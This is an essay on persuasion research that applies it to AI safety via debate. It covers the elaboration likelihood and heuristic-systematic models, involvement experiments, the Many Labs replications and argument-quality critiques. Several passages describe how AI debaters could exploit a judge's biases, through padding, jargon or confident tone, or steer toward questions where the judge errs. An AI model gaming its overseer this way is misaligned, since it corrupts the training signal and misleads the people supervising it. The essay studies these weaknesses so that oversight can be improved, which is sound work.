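# Argument Quality and Peripheral Cues in Persuasion and Debate Verdicts

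## Debate verdicts and the two-process models of persuasion

Persuasion is a change in someone's attitude or judgment brought about by a message. Social psychologists have studied it for about a century, and since around 1980 much of their work has focused on the difference between being persuaded by the reasons in a message and being persuaded by other cues, such as who is speaking, how sure the speaker sounds or how long the message is. The distinction now matters in AI safety too, because some researchers propose to supervise advanced AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a judge. The verdict then serves as a training signal, so it matters a good deal whether the judge is responding to the reasons or to other cues.

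Suppose a judge has to decide whether a letter dated 1791 is genuine. She has never seen the letter and knows nothing about old paper. One side argues in two sentences that the watermark belongs to a mill that opened in 1804, so nobody could have written on this sheet in 1791. The other side writes six paragraphs on the slant of the handwriting, the ink and the period spelling, uses the vocabulary of a document examiner, and declares the letter genuine beyond serious doubt. Nobody disputes any of the facts, but a competent forgery would have the same handwriting, ink and spelling.

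*Argument quality* is how strong the reasons in a message are. Here, the two-sentence message has the better reasons. A *peripheral cue* is a feature of a message or its source that can change a judgment without any scrutiny of the arguments. The long message's length, technical words and certainty are all peripheral cues. *Elaboration* is the amount of thought a person gives to the arguments. A judge who asks whether a forger could also have matched the handwriting is elaborating, and she will see that the long message's argument is weak. If she is tired or does not much care, its six expert-sounding paragraphs may well look like the better case.

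### AI safety via debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two agents receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge was a person in the original proposal but is often a weaker AI model in later work. The agents learn this zero-sum game through self-play, each trying to win. The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. For example, if one debater argues for six paragraphs that a letter is genuine, the other can reply in one line that a good forger would have got all those details right. Debaters need to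 attack only one weak point, which keeps the exchange short enough for a judge who could never examine the whole question.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. The judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. With optimal play over polynomially many turns, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same kind of judge checking a single agent's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose answers are easy to verify once somebody supplies them. The theorist stipulates this judge's abilities, which isn't possible with human judges. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) therefore called on social scientists to find out whether people are good enough judges.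 They expected debate to extend the reasoning of a strong judge and enlarge the biases of a weak one, but they did not claim to know which kind people are. Since the AI systems of 2019 could not yet hold such debates in natural language, they proposed experiments with people as both the debaters and the judge. They also insisted on testing the *winning* strategy, because honesty might beat a clumsy liar but lose to a practiced one.

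This worry has persisted among researchers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year as the proposal, bluntly raises the question of whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, still describe debate as needing truthful arguments to have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. One judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training with an AI model as the judge, includes the instruction "Ignore persuasive language", which would be pointless if persuasive language did not influence such judges.

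In the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree. Experimenters usually simplify this by taking questions with known answers and assigning one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can measure *verdict accuracy*, the share of verdicts that pick the correct answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote simultaneously, and the researchers also ran every debate with the order of the arguments swapped, in case position alone swayed the judge. Their comparison condition was *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for a single assigned answer, which may be wrong, and the judge puts questions to it. A judge can reach a correct verdict because she followed the arguments or because the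 correct side happened to sound better, and accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, persuasion research had produced many findings but little agreement about them. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, recall that nearly every variable, even the speaker's expertise, seemed to increase persuasion in some situations, decrease it in others, and sometimes have no effect. Their elaboration likelihood model (ELM) attributes these inconsistencies to differences in how much people were thinking. They assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot scrutinize every message, so the effort people put in varies with the person and the situation.

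Elaboration takes both motivation and ability. Motivation rises with *involvement*, which is how far the issue affects the person judging it, and with *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. Ability depends on prior knowledge, distraction and whether the message is comprehensible. A debate judge may badly want the right answer but lack the knowledge to weigh the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo expect people in that position to do what thinking they can and then rely on cues such as the credibility of the source. This prediction is awkward for debate, which is meant to help judges with questions beyond their own knowledge.

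When motivation and ability are both high, people take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They weigh the arguments against what they already know, and their attitude depends on whether favorable or unfavorable thoughts predominate. When either is low, any persuasion takes the peripheral route, through a cue that attaches a good or bad feeling to the position or allows a quick guess about its validity. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer from the material. The other has not, and guesses "b" because "c" has already come up twice. The unprepared student may be thinking quite hard, but not about the subject. Elaboration includes only thinking about the merits of the arguments, so a judge who spends ten minutes wondering why the handwriting side sounds so sure of itself has hardly elaborated at all.

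The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and between them arguments and cues both count. The model's central prediction is that as an audience scrutinizes the arguments more closely, arguments gain weight and cues lose it. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, stresses that this is a claim about relative weight. Argument quality may still have some influence on an inattentive audience, as may the speaker's credibility on an attentive one.

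In the ELM, the same variable can serve as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much people elaborate and in which direction. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows two riders in the mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. The scenery is relevant information to a teenage smoker who cares about image, but a pleasant backdrop to an older nonsmoker. The list may give a smoker over fifty real information about health, while a teenage nonsmoker may notice only that there are a lot of reasons. This flexibility is realistic, but it makes the model harder to test, because one can explain almost any result afterwards by giving the variable a different role. Researchers really test the model only when they commit to a role in advance or measure what people were thinking.

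The central route does not guarantee a correct answer either. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, which brings out the strengths of cogent arguments and the flaws in specious ones, from biased elaboration, which favors either positive or negative thoughts about the message. The "merits" in their definition are those the audience perceives, so a strong argument in these experiments may or may not be sound.

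According to the last of the model's seven postulates, attitudes that people form by the central route should last longer, predict behavior better and resist counterarguments better than attitudes that rest on cues. The reasoning is that someone who evaluates each argument repeatedly consults her existing knowledge and so ties the new attitude firmly to it, while someone who goes by a cue may consult that knowledge once or not at all. People may also feel more confident in a view that they remember working out. If the postulate is right, a debate judge who sided with the six paragraphs because they sounded expert should be fairly easy to win back, provided that the opponent gets another turn and the judge reads it with more care.

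### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished accepting a message's arguments from accepting its conclusion. In systematic processing, a person works through the arguments and bases her view of the conclusion on them. In heuristic processing, she applies a simple rule and may accept the conclusion without having taken in the arguments. Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, give "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength" as examples of such rules. People learn these rules from experience and store them like other knowledge, so a rule affects a judgment only if it comes to mind and the person considers it a usable guide in the situation.

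The heuristic-systematic model (HSM) uses two principles to explain how far people go beyond heuristics. Under the least-effort principle, people prefer the easier way of reaching a judgment. Under the sufficiency principle, they keep thinking until they are confident enough. Let *c* be a person's confidence in her judgment and *c\** the confidence she wants. While *c* is below *c\**, she keeps thinking. She uses heuristics first because they take little effort, then systematic processing if *c* is still too low and she has the capacity for it. Higher stakes raise *c\** and fresh doubt lowers *c*, so either should produce more thinking.

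Under that rule, the judge stops thinking once she feels confident enough, whether or not she is right, and a fluent, expert-sounding message may make her that confident before she reaches the flaw. Paying her for a correct verdict should raise *c\**, but that helps only if she is able to do the extra thinking. The later version of the model also covers people who care less about accuracy than about defending a view they already hold or getting along with somebody. Chaiken and Ledgerwood expect both motives to make people selective about which rules and arguments they use.

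O'Keefe argues that in a world of specialized knowledge, it can be quite rational to rely on a heuristic such as trusting a credible source, especially for someone who is not going to study the details. But Chaiken noted that a person who relies too much on simple rules will accept some conclusions she would have rejected on scrutiny, and reject some she would have accepted. That may be acceptable in ordinary life, but debate can make such errors more frequent, for a reason that Irving (2025) sets out formally in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Suppose the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions *x* drawn from a distribution *μ*. This bound may hold for the questions people normally meet but fail for the questions debaters put to the judge, since trained debaters could steer toward the small region where the judge goes wrong. A rule such as "longer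 is stronger" seems vulnerable to this. It does little harm while length and strength go together, but a debater who learns to pad a bad argument can exploit it.

### Where the two models differ

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credited the ELM and the HSM with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their day, and for many purposes the two are interchangeable. Both predict that cues matter most when people lack the motivation or ability to think. Their proponents do not quite agree on how the models differ. O'Keefe gives the better account: in the ELM, more elaboration means cues have less influence, while in the HSM that is one of several possible outcomes. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write instead that the ELM's two routes are mutually exclusive, while the HSM's heuristic and systematic processing can occur at the same time. But Petty and Cacioppo, in the ELM's own text, describe the routes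 as the extremes of a continuum.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood list three ways that cues and careful thought can interact. Careful thought may turn up information that contradicts the cue and overrides it (attenuation). When the cue and the arguments point the same way, both may add to the effect (additivity). When the arguments are ambiguous, the cue may affect how a person interprets them (bias). The ELM also allows for bias, because it lets a variable bias the direction of elaboration, so the models differ less than their rivalry suggests. The remaining difference still matters for debate. Under the ELM's trade-off, getting judges to think harder should steadily reduce the influence of confidence or length. Under the HSM, these cues may still influence a diligent judge, especially when she cannot tell how good the arguments are, as will often happen in debates about difficult questions.

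The HSM is also more specific about when people stop thinking, because it considers the gap between the confidence they have and the confidence they want. The ELM covers a wider range of cues, including pleasant associations that involve no rule.

### Why experiments vary arguments and cues separately

In the letter example, argument quality and cues vary together, so a single verdict is compatible with either process. A judge who sides with the watermark argument may have seen its force, or she may just like brevity. If she sides with the handwriting argument, its length and confidence may have swayed her, or she may have thought the matter through and judged its reasons better.

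Researchers get around this by crossing the two. They write four versions of a message, with strong or weak arguments and with or without the cue, and show each version to a different group. The watermark argument would appear once in two plain sentences and once at length in a confident expert voice, and so would the handwriting argument. Let *V* be the share of people in a group who accept the conclusion. The effect of argument quality is then

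[*V*(strong, cue) + *V*(strong, no cue) − *V*(weak, cue) − *V*(weak, no cue)] / 2

and the effect of the cue is

[*V*(strong, cue) + *V*(weak, cue) − *V*(strong, no cue) − *V*(weak, no cue)] / 2.

Factors such as involvement change how much people think about the arguments. The elaboration likelihood model (ELM) and the heuristic-systematic model (HSM) both predict that more thought will increase the effect of argument quality on the verdict. The ELM predicts that it will also weaken the effect of peripheral cues, while the HSM allows cues to keep some influence, depending on what the arguments are like. Many experimenters also ask people to list their thoughts, because two people can reach the same verdict in different ways.

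The design depends on sound manipulations of argument strength and peripheral cues. In most experiments, "strong" arguments are those that drew mainly favorable thoughts in a pretest, so the label describes how an audience reacted. Cues are just as hard to isolate. One of the first crossed experiments, by Chaiken, varied the content of the message by changing the number of arguments, but Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments as a peripheral cue.

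Researchers who apply this design to debate have the same difficulty separating cues from arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters argue over detective stories with known culprits, and gave one side a rhetorical style meant to exploit a bias in the judge. The styles relied on anchoring to early information, fallacious reasoning, jargon or greater length. Each style appeared sometimes on the side accusing the culprit and sometimes on the side accusing an innocent suspect, and the researchers rewrote only that side's arguments and rebuttals. This separates the effect of the style from the correctness of the answer, but it does not fully separate cues from arguments. Jargon comes close to a pure cue, but a fallacy is a defect in the argument, and the longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason,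 which a careful judge would be right to count.

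## How the amount of thought shifts weight between arguments and cues

Researchers can measure how much argument quality and a peripheral cue each move people by crossing the two in an experiment. To test whether thinking shifts weight from the cue to the arguments, they also have to get some people to think harder than others. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, did this by changing the date when a proposed exam policy would take effect.

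### The comprehensive exam experiment

The researchers told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted advice on policy changes, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student listened to one recording over headphones in a separate cubicle. In every recording, the same man argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating, which was contrary to student opinion.

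Half the students read that the changes would start the following year, and half that they would start in ten years. Students in the ten-year group would be long gone by then, so they had little reason to care. Some students read that the tape was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and others that a class at a local high school had supposedly written the report. The strong and weak versions of the message each gave eight arguments and were the same length. The strong version used statistics and other data, such as figures showing that the exam had reversed a decline in standardized test scores at other universities. The weak version used opinion and anecdote, such as a story about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

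Afterwards the students rated comprehensive exams on two attitude scales, and the researchers converted the ratings to standard scores. A score of zero is the average across everyone in the study, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| Involvement | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
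| Low | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Argument quality made more difference when students were highly involved. The strong-argument groups averaged (0.64 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.625 and the weak-argument groups averaged (−0.38 − 0.58) / 2 = −0.48, a gap of about 1.10 units. Under low involvement, the gap was 0.14 − (−0.195), or about 0.34. Source expertise made more difference under low involvement, where the gap between expert and non-expert sources was 0.325 − (−0.38), or about 0.71. Under high involvement, it was 0.13 − 0.015, or about 0.12.

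A debate judge may well face a weak case that sounds expert and a strong case that doesn't. No student in this experiment heard both, but we can compare the groups that heard each. Uninvolved students liked the exam more after the commission's weak arguments (0.25) than after the high school class's strong ones (−0.12), though a gap that small could be due to chance. Involved students liked it more after the class's strong arguments (0.61) than after the commission's weak ones (−0.38).

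With about 18 students in each group, these means are noisy. The researchers tested the differences with an *F* ratio, which compares the variation an effect accounts for with the variation among people who received the same treatment. An experiment of this size needs an *F* of about 3.91 to reach the usual 5 percent significance level. The overall effects of argument quality (*F* = 20.35) and expertise (*F* = 16.24) are well above that. The claim about thinking depends on the interactions, which are much weaker. The interaction between involvement and argument quality has an *F* of 6.05, and the interaction between involvement and expertise, which is the evidence that involved people care less about the source, barely reaches significance at 3.92.

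The researchers later surveyed 18 students who had heard no tape and who averaged −0.18. Only the involved students who heard strong arguments differed reliably from this baseline. Uninvolved students who heard the commission's case leaned toward the exam, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The students also rated how qualified the author was to speak on the topic. Attributing the message to the Carnegie Commission instead of the high school class raised this rating from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale, while replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. People evidently judge a speaker's expertise partly by what the speaker says, so even a cue as simple as a label isn't fully separate from the arguments.

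Memory doesn't explain the results. Students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 versus 3.2), but involvement didn't affect recall, and the number of arguments a student remembered barely correlated with agreement. Petty and colleagues concluded that argument quality affects agreement through how people evaluate the arguments. A judge who can repeat both sides' points accurately may still not have weighed them.

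### Chaiken's experiments and the problem of counting arguments

Chaiken had reported a similar pattern a year earlier. Her first experiment, with 183 University of Massachusetts students in the final analysis, used an interview with a university administrator who either praised undergraduates or called them irresponsible and immature. He then gave either two or six arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to trimesters. To raise involvement, Chaiken told some students that they would discuss the same topic at a later session.

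On a 15-point scale, six arguments produced about 1.7 points more opinion change than two among involved students, who expected to discuss the topic, and about 0.8 more among uninvolved students, who did not. Likability added about 0.6 points among involved students and 1.4 among uninvolved students. When each group was tested separately, only the number of arguments had a significant effect on involved students, and only likability had one on uninvolved students, as Chaiken had predicted. But a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other do not show that the effects differ between the groups. The interaction tests compare the effects directly, and neither was significant (*p* = 0.24 and 0.25).

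In her second experiment, eighty students at the University of Toronto read either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker, about a switch to trimesters that would come in 1981 or in 1985. Among the uninvolved students, who were told 1985, the likable speaker with one argument moved opinion by 4.68 points, compared with 2.18 for the unlikable speaker with five. Among those told 1981, the five arguments moved opinion more, by 3.73 points to 2.78, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The interaction between involvement and the type of message was significant this time (*F* = 4.30), mainly because the uninvolved students favored the likable speaker so strongly.

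Chaiken also had an assistant phone the students from the first experiment about ten days later, supposedly for a campus opinion survey. Students who had expected to discuss the topic had largely kept their new opinions. Among the others, the change that the likable administrator had produced fell from 2.59 points to 1.65. This gives some support to the ELM's postulate that attitudes last longer when people have thought about the arguments.

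Petty and colleagues were not convinced that Chaiken's involved students had thought about the arguments at all. People can notice that a message makes six points rather than two without considering its content, and may prefer the side with more points. If so, involvement made these students swap one cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo tested this idea in 1984 with messages of three and nine arguments. The 1981 experiment always used eight arguments, so their quality could make a difference only if students considered their content.

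That experiment is therefore the better test of whether people respond to content. But Chaiken's cue was also stronger than a label, because readers found her likable administrator more expert, trustworthy and sincere as well as nicer. Ratings of his expertise correlated with opinion change among both involved students (*r* = 0.25) and uninvolved ones (*r* = 0.29), so the involved students may not have ignored the source as completely as the group averages suggest.

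### Looking for the thinking itself

These results all concern what people ended up believing. The theories also cover what went through people's minds, which researchers have tried to find out mainly by asking people to list their thoughts and by interrupting them.

In her thought-listing task, Chaiken gave students three minutes to write down their thoughts. Two raters classified each thought as about the message or the speaker, and as positive, negative or neutral. "Reason for trimester not sound logically" counted as a negative thought about the message, and "He was very polite" as a positive thought about the speaker. If involved people base their opinions on the arguments, thoughts about the message should predict opinions better among them than among uninvolved people.

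In Chaiken's study, thoughts about the message correlated more strongly with opinion change among involved students (0.41 for positive thoughts and −0.32 for negative ones) than among uninvolved students (0.20 and −0.16). Involved students also spent longer reading. But with 89 and 94 students in the two groups, the gap between 0.41 and 0.20 could be due to chance. Chaiken also asked for opinions before she asked for thoughts, so some students may have been explaining an opinion they had just given.

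Experiments that vary argument quality are more informative. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) describes one that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1979. Involvement increased favorable thoughts and agreement when the message was strong, but increased unfavorable thoughts and reduced agreement when it was weak. Involvement thus made people more sensitive to the difference between the two messages. A general tendency for involved people to be more agreeable or more stubborn would not easily explain this reversal.

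Distraction experiments change people's ability to think instead of their motivation. People listen to a message while doing another task, such as tracking flashes on a screen. If distraction only made the message harder to take in, it should make every message less persuasive. If it interferes with evaluation, it should make strong messages less persuasive, because people have fewer favorable thoughts, and weak messages more persuasive, because people miss their flaws. Chaiken cites experiments from the 1970s in which distraction often increased persuasion by hindering criticism. In one of these, Petty, Wells and Brock's 1976 *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, the direction of the effect depended on how easy the arguments were to criticize.

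These experiments are good evidence that thinking makes strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, since distraction affects thinking without giving anyone a new stake in the issue. They are much weaker evidence about cues. A distracted listener may accept a weak argument just because she hasn't noticed its flaws, regardless of the speaker's credentials. A debater with a bad case could benefit from an overloaded judge for the same reason.

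### Stiff's objection

In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a dissertation on the ELM, Stiff (1985) questioned why people would have to choose between arguments and cues. Somebody who cares about an issue could examine the arguments and also check who is making them. Stiff thought the ELM implicitly assumed that people could process only one kind of information at a time, and he objected that Petty and Cacioppo had never tested this. Their 1981 results showed that expertise had more influence on uninvolved students, but they had not measured whether those students paid more attention to it.

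Stiff preferred a model by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which mental capacity is elastic, so people who care more can put in more effort. A moderate rise in involvement might therefore lead people to use both the arguments and the source more. To test this, Stiff combined the results of earlier studies. As involvement increased, the effect of supporting evidence on attitudes rose steadily, while the effect of the source's credibility rose at first but then fell.

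An experiment with only two levels of involvement can easily miss a curve like that. Comparing moderate with high involvement will show credibility losing influence, while comparing indifference with moderate involvement will show it gaining influence. The 1981 result could be correct for the two groups Petty and colleagues tested and still be a poor guide to what happens when a completely bored judge becomes mildly interested.

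Petty and three colleagues published a reply in *Communication Monographs* in 1987. The bottleneck criticism does not apply to the ELM as stated in 1986, because under that version both arguments and cues can affect persuasion when the amount of thought is between the two extremes.

The ELM can also accommodate the curve. A year before Stiff's review, Petty and Cacioppo proposed in *Source Factors and the Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that the source acts as a simple cue when people are unlikely to think about a message, but affects how much they think when they are moderately likely to. A credible source may then persuade a moderately interested person that the message is worth thinking about.

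The ELM predicts that arguments will have more effect on people who know enough to evaluate them, but Stiff's review found no sign that knowledge changed the effect of supporting evidence. Knowledge may still matter, because the studies didn't set out to vary it as they did involvement. Even so, the ELM's claims about ability had less support than its claims about motivation.

### Different reasons to care

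Involvement can mean several things. Johnson and Eagly combined 38 studies and separated them by why the issue mattered to people. In some studies it touched their values, in some it affected their practical goals, and in others it mattered for the impression they would make, because they expected an audience to learn their opinion. The comprehensive exam belongs in the second group, and Chaiken's first experiment, in which students expected a discussion, belongs in the third.

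For each study, Johnson and Eagly calculated *d*, the difference in persuasion between highly involved and less involved people, in standard deviations. When values were at stake, involved people were harder to persuade (*d* = −0.48), and strong arguments reduced their resistance but did not remove it. When people expected an audience, involvement reduced persuasion slightly (−0.17), whether the arguments were strong or weak. Only practical involvement produced the pattern the ELM predicts, in which involved people are persuaded more by strong arguments and less by weak ones. A judge who cares about a debate because it touches her politics may therefore follow the arguments no better than a judge who cares less.

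Even the practical studies had inconsistent results. Johnson and Eagly noticed that the predicted pattern came mostly from Petty, Cacioppo and researchers with ties to Ohio State University.

| Studies of practical involvement | *d*, strong arguments | *d*, weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.57 |
| Ohio State group | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1.14 |
| Other researchers | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

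The last column gives the interaction, or how much involvement widens the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments. If involvement raises persuasion by 0.31 for strong arguments and lowers it by 0.26 for weak ones, the interaction is 0.57. The Ohio State group found an interaction about nine times as large as other researchers did. Neither of those other researchers' averages, for strong or for weak arguments, differs reliably from zero.

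Johnson and Eagly could not explain this. They had 182 undergraduates rate the arguments, and the Ohio State group's strong and weak messages differed no more in strength than other researchers' did. The group may have been better at making students feel involved, but 40 percent of the studies had no suitable check on involvement. It may also have been less willing to publish weak results. Because Johnson and Eagly came up with the grouping after looking at the data, the contrast probably overstates the real difference, but it is too large to ignore. The studies also covered a narrow range of topics, with 11 of the 20 using comprehensive exams for college students.

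The results for weak arguments were especially unstable, and Johnson and Eagly suggest a reason that fits the heuristic-systematic model (HSM). Poor reasons for a proposal don't necessarily give an involved person a good reason to reject it. She may wait for better information and hardly change her attitude.

Carpenter returned to the interaction between argument quality and type of processing in a 2015 meta-analysis. Average effect sizes for such interactions need careful handling. *Think Unique*, a study of how feeling unique affects resistance to persuasion, based its sample size on an average correlation of 0.4 between such interactions and attitudes. Its power calculation gave a sample of 199 people, which is about right for a correlation of 0.2, whereas 0.4 would need only about 47. The interaction would explain 16 percent of the variance in attitudes at a correlation of 0.4, but 4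 percent at 0.2. The smaller figure is also close to what the 1981 experiment's *F* of 6.05 implies.

### Many Labs 3 and its sequels

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris compared students from the top and bottom thirds of a need for cognition scale, which measures how much people like to think. The students read either strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. Those who enjoyed thinking distinguished much more sharply between strong and weak arguments, and the interaction between need for cognition and argument strength explained 17 percent of the variance left over by other effects.

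Many Labs 3, in which laboratories at about 20 sites repeated ten psychological findings, reran this experiment with 2,365 participants, roughly twenty times the original number. Participants again rated the strong arguments as better than the weak ones (*F* = 79.9), but need for cognition made no detectable difference to the size of that effect (*F* = 0.13, *p* = 0.72). FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. That is fair to the experiment as a whole, but the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality, which was the part that tested the ELM, did not replicate.

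The failure might be due to the project's six-item version of the need for cognition scale, which was less reliable than the original 34 items, or to its inclusion of people with middling scores, whereas the original study compared only high and low scorers. But the replicators still found no interaction when they reran the analysis on only the top and bottom thirds. A more serious problem is that argument quality explained only about 3 percent of the variance, down from 59 percent in 1983, so careful readers had less of a difference between the strong and weak messages to notice. Yet sites with a larger argument effect tended, if anything, to show a smaller interaction.

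Petty and Cacioppo responded with a list of possible limitations in the replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these and found the interaction with a revised protocol but not with the Many Labs 3 protocol. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison in nine places with 1,219 participants. The revised protocol produced the interaction (*p* < 0.001), but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated. Its size was *f*² = 0.025, meaning that the interaction explained one-fortieth as much variance as the analysis left unexplained. On the same measure, the 1983 result is about 0.20, eight times as large.

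Ebersole and colleagues could not confirm that the revised protocol was better than the old one (*p* = 0.135). So it remains unclear whether Many Labs 3 failed to find the interaction because of its procedure or because the interaction is so small that only some experiments detect it. They still recommend the revised protocol, with large samples. An experiment needs a little over 300 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *f*² = 0.025. If involvement has an effect of about that size, experiments with 145 students would miss it about half the time and tend to overestimate it when they found it.

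The evidence still favors the claim that arguments matter more when people think harder. Studies of distraction, involvement and need for cognition all support it, and so does the nine-site replication, which was run by researchers with no obvious stake in the ELM. But the effect is probably much smaller than the 1981 means suggest, and it may depend on the topic and on why people care.

The evidence that cues matter *less* when people think more is weaker. Many Labs 3 and the nine-site follow-up varied argument quality but not the source, so they did not test this claim. Johnson and Eagly found too few studies of any one cue to pool them. The remaining evidence is an interaction in the 1981 experiment that barely reached significance, a nonsignificant one in Chaiken's first experiment, a second experiment in which she varied the speaker and the number of arguments together, and some older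 studies in which credibility mattered more to uninvolved people. Stiff's finding that credibility can gain influence before losing it counts against the claim. Getting a debate judge to think harder will probably help the side with the better arguments, but there is much less reason to expect it to reduce the advantage of sounding like the expert.

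## What counts as a strong argument, and whether strong means correct

A debate judge who thinks harder will probably give more weight to the better arguments, but only in the sense persuasion researchers used, which mostly depended on how audiences reacted. Researchers in the tradition of the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) call a message strong if it drew mainly favorable thoughts in a pretest where they asked people to think carefully, and weak if it drew mainly unfavorable ones.

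This pretest is convenient because it requires no theory of good reasoning. But it doesn't test whether the arguments are true, so an invented statistic that impresses people counts as a strong argument. Petty and Cacioppo, in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, remark that experimenters can choose topics for which they can construct strong arguments, "even if that requires fabricating information".

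### O'Keefe's objection

O'Keefe considers this treatment of argument quality indefensible because it defines an argument's quality by its effects. Since favorable thoughts persuade careful readers in the ELM, the prediction that strong arguments persuade these readers more than weak ones becomes nearly true by definition. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) quotes a 1990 textbook in which O'Keefe compared the finding to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. He added that if an experiment failed to produce the finding, researchers would not blame the model but would conclude that something was wrong with their arguments or that people hadn't been thinking enough.

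O'Keefe is right about the comparison between strong and weak arguments among careful readers, but the ELM also predicts when people will think carefully. The pretest measures how people react when instructed to think. It doesn't show whether students think harder about an exam policy that takes effect next year than about one that takes effect in ten years, or whether flashing lights interfere with thinking. Those predictions could fail, as the one about need for cognition did in Many Labs 3.

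Petty and Cacioppo admit that they "have ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious". They study how people process a message, which requires only two sets of arguments that a thoughtful person will react to differently. If swapping one set for the other changes a person's attitude, that person must have been paying attention to the content. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, therefore calls argument quality in this research "an expedient methodological tool".

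That defense of the experiments is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a judge who follows strong arguments will end up believing true things. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, points out that a pretest establishes only that a particular group found some arguments strong. Whether they were right to is a separate question. Petty and Cacioppo would probably agree, since they hold that attitudes cannot be correct in any absolute sense, and suspect that people regard an attitude as correct when it seems good for their well-being. This may be a sensible view of attitudes toward comprehensive exams, the topic of the 1981 messages, but it doesn't suit a factual question such as whether somebody wrote a letter in 1791.

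### Likelihood and desirability

O'Keefe also thought that Petty and Cacioppo's strong messages were better by ordinary standards. Their evidence was more relevant, their sources had less apparent self-interest, and the benefits they promised were more desirable. But the messages differed in all these ways at once, so nobody could tell which difference made them persuasive.

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, separated two qualities of an argument. An argument for a policy usually claims that the policy will have some consequence. A reader can judge how likely the consequence is, which Areni and Lutz call argument strength, and how desirable it would be, which they call argument valence. When they had people rate the exam arguments, the strong and weak ones differed in desirability but not in likelihood. The consequences in the strong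 arguments included higher starting salaries, while those in the weak ones included more parental support and even more student anxiety. Students who preferred the strong arguments may simply have liked the consequences more.

Either the weak arguments had no special flaws in likelihood, or the raters had missed them. To find out which, two judges in the 2002 study, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, analyzed all 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments. They used a method that sorts arguments into types and supplies critical questions for each type. One strong argument, for example, was that harder work and better teaching explained why grades at Duke University rose by 31 percent after the exam was introduced, compared with 8 percent at similar schools. For an explanation like this, the judges asked whether there was reason to doubt the rise in grades, whether the proposed causes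 were necessary for it, and whether another explanation was plausible. They thought it plausible that students had instead stopped wasting time on irrelevant subjects.

| Answers to the critical questions | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to the argument | 89.7% | 71.4% |
| Unfavorable to the argument | 3.1% | 25.3% |
| Unfavorable, about likelihood | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Unfavorable, about desirability | 0% | 10.7% |

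The last two rows break down the unfavorable answers. The weak arguments did have more flaws in likelihood, which Areni and Lutz's raters had apparently overlooked. Reassuringly, the strong arguments were also stronger by a standard that doesn't depend on audience reactions. But the judges found no reason to doubt the rise in grades at Duke. They were assessing the reasoning and took the reported figures on trust, so an invented figure would have passed.

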